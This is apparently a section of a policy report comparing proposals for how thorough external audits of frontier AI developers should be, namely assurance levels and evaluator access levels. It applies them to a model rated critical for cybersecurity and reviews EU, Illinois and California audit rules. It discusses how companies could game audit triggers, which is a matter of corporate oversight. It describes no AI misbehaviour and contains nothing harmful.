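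Someone would have to measure the gap, for example by finding out when the best system of the day first reached the new model's score on a test. If a model scores 72 and the record passed 72 ten weeks earlier, the model is about ten weeks behind. But the same model could be ten weeks behind in programming and ten months behind in biology, so the measured gap depends on the choice of tests. The illustration also covers systems that a company has built but not released. Outsiders can't test those without the company's help, so they may not know that a developer belongs in the AAL-2 group.

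Brundage and colleagues offer only general guidance, because they think prescribing much more at this stage would be neither desirable nor realistic. They say lower levels may be appropriate where a mistaken audit would do less harm, and higher levels for the risks that worry people most and where a company has strong incentives to cut corners. They suggest AAL-4 for verifying agreements between states, and think domestic regulators might also need it if AI became so dangerous that much uncertainty about safeguards was no longer tolerable.

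### The size of the change and the stakes of the decision

Charnock and colleagues base the assurance level on the model. They suggest AL1 for a minor update, or for a new model with low systemic risk (the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models). AL2 might suit a release with a significant jump in capabilities.

The paper's conditions for AL3 differ between its summary and its main text. In the summary, any one of three conditions is enough: a step-change in capabilities, a deployment decision that depends on the evaluation, or privacy-preserving tools that can support white-box access. In the main text, a deployment decision that depends on the evaluation justifies AL3 only if the model also shows a significant jump in capabilities. A modest upgrade whose release depended on the evaluation would therefore qualify for AL3 under the summary but not under the main text.

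The condition about privacy-preserving tools concerns the drawbacks of giving access, not the danger of the model. A company that can give white-box access safely has less reason to refuse it, even for a low-risk model. An AL3 evaluation therefore doesn't imply that anyone thought the model was especially dangerous.

The table applies both sets of recommendations to four situations. It is an interpretation, since neither group discusses these cases side by side.

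| Situation | AAL | Access Level |
|---|---|---|
| Minor update by a leading developer | AAL-2 | AL1 |
| Significant capability jump at a company six months behind | AAL-1 | AL2 |
| Step-change at a leading developer, with release depending on the evaluation | AAL-2 | AL3 |
| Agreement between states | Possibly AAL-4 | None suggested |

Each of these triggers has a weakness. Closeness to the frontier is relative, so a company can drop out of the AAL-2 group without becoming any safer. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon last year can still do so after three rivals have overtaken it, although the danger may have fallen if governments have improved their defences.

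A trigger based on the size of each change can miss a gradual increase. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and ten updates each add two percentage points. The model would then solve 60%, although no single update was significant. The company could prevent this by measuring each change from the last version that received an AL2 evaluation. It would also have to count changes outside the model, such as changes to how a product coordinates several copies of it. Brundage and colleagues mention that companies have made such changes without giving outsiders early access to reassess the risks.

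The stakes of the decision are probably the best reason for a thorough evaluation, but a company could abuse this trigger as Charnock and colleagues word it. A company that had already decided to release a model could claim that nothing depended on the evaluation, so AL3 was unnecessary. A better test would be whether a bad result ought to change the decision.

The company also has to choose a level before outside evaluators have measured the model's capabilities. Brundage and colleagues want access to be proportional to how risky people believe the company's systems are before the audit, but much of the evidence for that belief will come from the company's own tests. If those tests were poor, they could justify an evaluation too shallow to reveal the mistake. Evaluators could start at the level the company's results suggest, with the right to move to a higher level if they find something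 unexpected.

### The cost of an audit and the cost of a mistake

A higher level costs more, so it is worth choosing only if it prevents enough harm. In simple terms, the higher level is worthwhile if

extra cost < (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *L*

where *L* is the loss from a missed danger, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of that loss after an audit at the lower and the higher level.

In the earlier example, a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous ability. An audit that detects the ability half the time leaves a 10% chance that the ability exists and the auditors have missed it. An audit that detects it 95% of the time leaves a 1% chance. If the better audit costs $600,000 more (roughly the difference between the estimates for AAL-1 and AAL-2) and every missed ability leads to a loss, the better audit is worth the extra money when the loss exceeds about $6.7 million.

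Most missed abilities would not lead to a disaster, and finding one helps only if the company acts on it, so the risk of disaster would fall by much less than nine percentage points. But the possible losses are much larger. For a loss of $1 billion, the extra $600,000 would be justified if it reduced the probability of the loss by at least 0.06 percentage points, or about one in 1,700.

These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the true probabilities. They still suggest that the audit fee is rarely a good reason to choose a low level for a model that could cause a catastrophe. Delay, the exposure of secrets and the shortage of auditors are stronger reasons. With only a few hundred specialists available, a long audit of a fairly harmless system may take auditors away from a dangerous one.

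An audit can also exaggerate a danger, which may delay a useful product or lead the company to spend money on unnecessary safeguards. Charnock and colleagues argue that more access and time reduce this kind of error too, because evaluators can repeat their tests and understand the results in context. A higher assurance level can therefore benefit the company as well as the public.

The company still has an incentive to choose too low a level, because it normally pays for the audit, while much of the loss from a cyberattack or an epidemic would fall on other people. This is a good reason to let a regulator, an insurer or a major customer set the minimum. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audit requirements when they buy AI systems, with particularly strong ones for high-stakes areas such as health and defence.

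### Capability as a stand-in for risk

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by its performance because they want to focus on what systems can do. Computing power, revenue and spending are only indirect signs of that. Regulators often prefer such signs because rules based on them are easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

However, an indirect sign of risk can become unreliable. Early rules for frontier AI relied on the computing power used for pre-training, the first, general stage of a language model's training. Since then, reinforcement learning and test-time compute (the computing power a model uses while answering) have become relatively more important. A developer can now make a model considerably more capable without any more pre-training, and a rule that counts only pre-training would not reflect that increase.

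Measuring performance directly avoids this problem but creates others. A system trained on specialised biological data might be dangerous and still score poorly on general tests, which would put it outside the definition of frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest several thresholds, any one of which would trigger an audit. One could cover general capabilities and others could cover specific dangers.

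A threshold measured in months also changes with the pace of progress. If the best score on a test rises from 60 to 80 in a year, a model that scores 70 is less than a year behind. If the best score rises only from 78 to 80, the same model is more than a year behind and no longer counts as frontier AI. A slowdown could therefore leave very few systems within the definition, even though the excluded ones would be as dangerous as before.

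The more general objection is that capability differs from risk, because a very capable model behind strong controls can do less harm than a less capable one with weak controls. Brundage and colleagues accept this when they warn auditors against judging a whole system by the model inside it.

This objection is weaker than it seems when deciding how thorough an audit should be, because the auditors' job includes finding out whether the controls work. If a company could get a lighter audit by claiming to have strong safeguards, it would escape the examination that might prove the claim false. It makes more sense to base the level on what the model could do if its safeguards failed, and to let the auditors consider the safeguards in their conclusion. Capability is then a reasonable starting point, but a company with poor security or a strong motive to hide problems should get a more demanding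 audit than its models' capabilities alone would justify.

Any threshold will misclassify some companies. If it is too low, a start-up that can't afford even an AAL-1 audit might abandon a useful product, and high demand for audits could encourage auditors to rush. If it is too high, dangerous developers will escape proper scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators with technical expertise could quickly grant exemptions, and that any threshold written into rules should be easy to change.

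### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI placed its GPT-6 Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. Neither group of proposers has said which assurance level should apply to the model, so the following is this report's own application of their recommendations.

The recommended AAL for OpenAI depends first on how close the company is to the frontier. If Astra was within three months of the state of the art when OpenAI produced it, which is hard to doubt, the near-term goal is AAL-2. The Critical rating doesn't affect this goal, which would be the same for a developer whose equally advanced model had no dangerous hacking abilities.

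The suggestions for the Access Levels lead to AL3 for Astra, because reaching the highest danger level in a company's own framework plausibly counts as a step-change in capabilities. If the decision to release Astra also depended on outside tests, the model would meet the stricter conditions in the paper's main text too.

The recommendations differ even more after the release. Suppose OpenAI makes a minor update to Astra. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, so the evaluators could lose their white-box access even though the model was still at the Critical level. That would be unwise, because a small change to a filter could make a dangerous ability available to many more people. Under the AALs, OpenAI's goal would still be AAL-2, since the goal depends on the company's position and not on the latest change.

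OpenAI could use both schemes together. Evaluators with AL3 access could look for hidden hacking abilities in Astra as part of an AAL-2 audit that also covered the company's security and its release decision.

Even this combination might not be enough. AAL-2 auditors assume that the company is not deceiving them, and a developer with a valuable model to release has a reason to play down its dangers. The general guidance from Brundage and colleagues about serious risks and strong incentives therefore suggests AAL-3 for Astra, although their specific recommendation stops at AAL-2. This difference is easier to understand if AAL-2 is a goal that companies can soon achieve, rather than an estimate of what the most dangerous models require.

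No one could carry out an AAL-3 audit in 2026, and none of the assessments OpenAI announced that November met all the criteria for AAL-2. The proposers do not say what a company should do when the appropriate level is unavailable. It could delay the release, limit the model to a small group of users, or release it and state plainly which dangers the auditors could not rule out.

### What the rules ask for instead

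The provisions of the EU Code of Practice that Charnock and colleagues cite do not specify an assurance level. The Code's three standards for "appropriate" access rank techniques by how advanced they are, not by how confident an evaluator must be. Evaluators should receive information such as training data and past test results where appropriate for the risk and the evaluation method, so they can receive more when the risk is greater, but the Code does not specify how much more.

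Companies sign the Code voluntarily, and in return regulators presume that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, signatories must undergo independent external evaluations, at least if they can find qualified evaluators. Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote their paper. The Code contains criteria for deciding whether a model is "similarly safe" to another. Brundage and colleagues think that auditors will need comparable criteria to decide when a change to a product is large enough to require a new assessment.

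The White House accord of September 2026 also calls for outside audits of AI companies. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that signed it can still choose how thorough an audit to commission.

Illinois will require large frontier AI developers to commission an independent audit every year from January 1, 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, and the earlier frontier AI laws in California and New York do not require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

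This threshold counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training, which avoids one of the problems described above, but it leaves out test-time compute. It also treats all companies above it alike, so a developer at the frontier has the same duty to commission an audit as one that is two years behind. A small company with a very dangerous model has no such duty until its revenue grows.

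The audit provision in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but does not specify a level of assurance. (This is the text the Senate passed, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no amendments by the House.) Accountants' standards offer both limited and reasonable assurance. The auditors' report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" and include a detailed assessment of its internal controls. Both requirements point towards reasonable assurance, because a limited-assurance statement that nothing has come to the auditors' attention would not directly answer the question of whether the developer has substantially complied.

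The Illinois audit is closest to a compliance review. The auditors check whether the developer has published a safety framework that covers the required subjects and has followed it. These subjects include the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company, so the audit covers more of the company than AAL-1 does. However, the auditors do not have to decide whether the framework is strict enough. Levi and colleagues say the audit covers the developer's obligations under the whole Act, but the text limits it to the section on frameworks, transparency reports and audits, which does not include the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

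Auditors must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The audit provision does not mention queries to a model, access to its internals or interviews with staff, and it sets no minimum length for an audit. One auditor might reasonably spend several months testing whether the developer's safeguards work as described, while another relies on documents.

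The independence rules are stricter than the disclosure required at AAL-1. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment must not depend on the audit's result. But the provision contains no cooling-off period, and the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so the rules do not meet AAL-3.

The report must describe the auditors' methods and the kind of information they reviewed, so readers will be able to tell something about how thorough each audit was. The developer has to publish the report within 30 days but may redact it to protect trade secrets or security. The developer must normally explain the nature of and reason for each redaction. Nothing in the provision forbids an auditor from also stating an AAL, which would make the report much easier to interpret.

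Levi and colleagues report that a developer that fails to commission an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The maximum penalty for a first violation is about the same as the lowest cost estimate for an AAL-2 audit. The penalty alone is therefore a weak incentive for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, although the damage to its reputation might cost far more.

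On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws about auditors, including SB 813, which requires the state to publish its criteria for designating independent verification organisations by January 1, 2028. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not specify an assurance level, but it requires the state to align its criteria with existing audit and assurance standards where practicable. The state could then ask each organisation to report the assurance level of its audits. Under the law, an audit that follows one of the identified standards is also relevant, but not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, so a court would have good reason to ask how thorough the audit was.

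The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits covered by the law. The legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) mentions no assurance level. It describes a signed statement that the auditor followed the law's requirements, which would not show how much evidence the auditor had examined. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, much like the cooling-off periods at AAL-2. According to the summary, the final version bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit.
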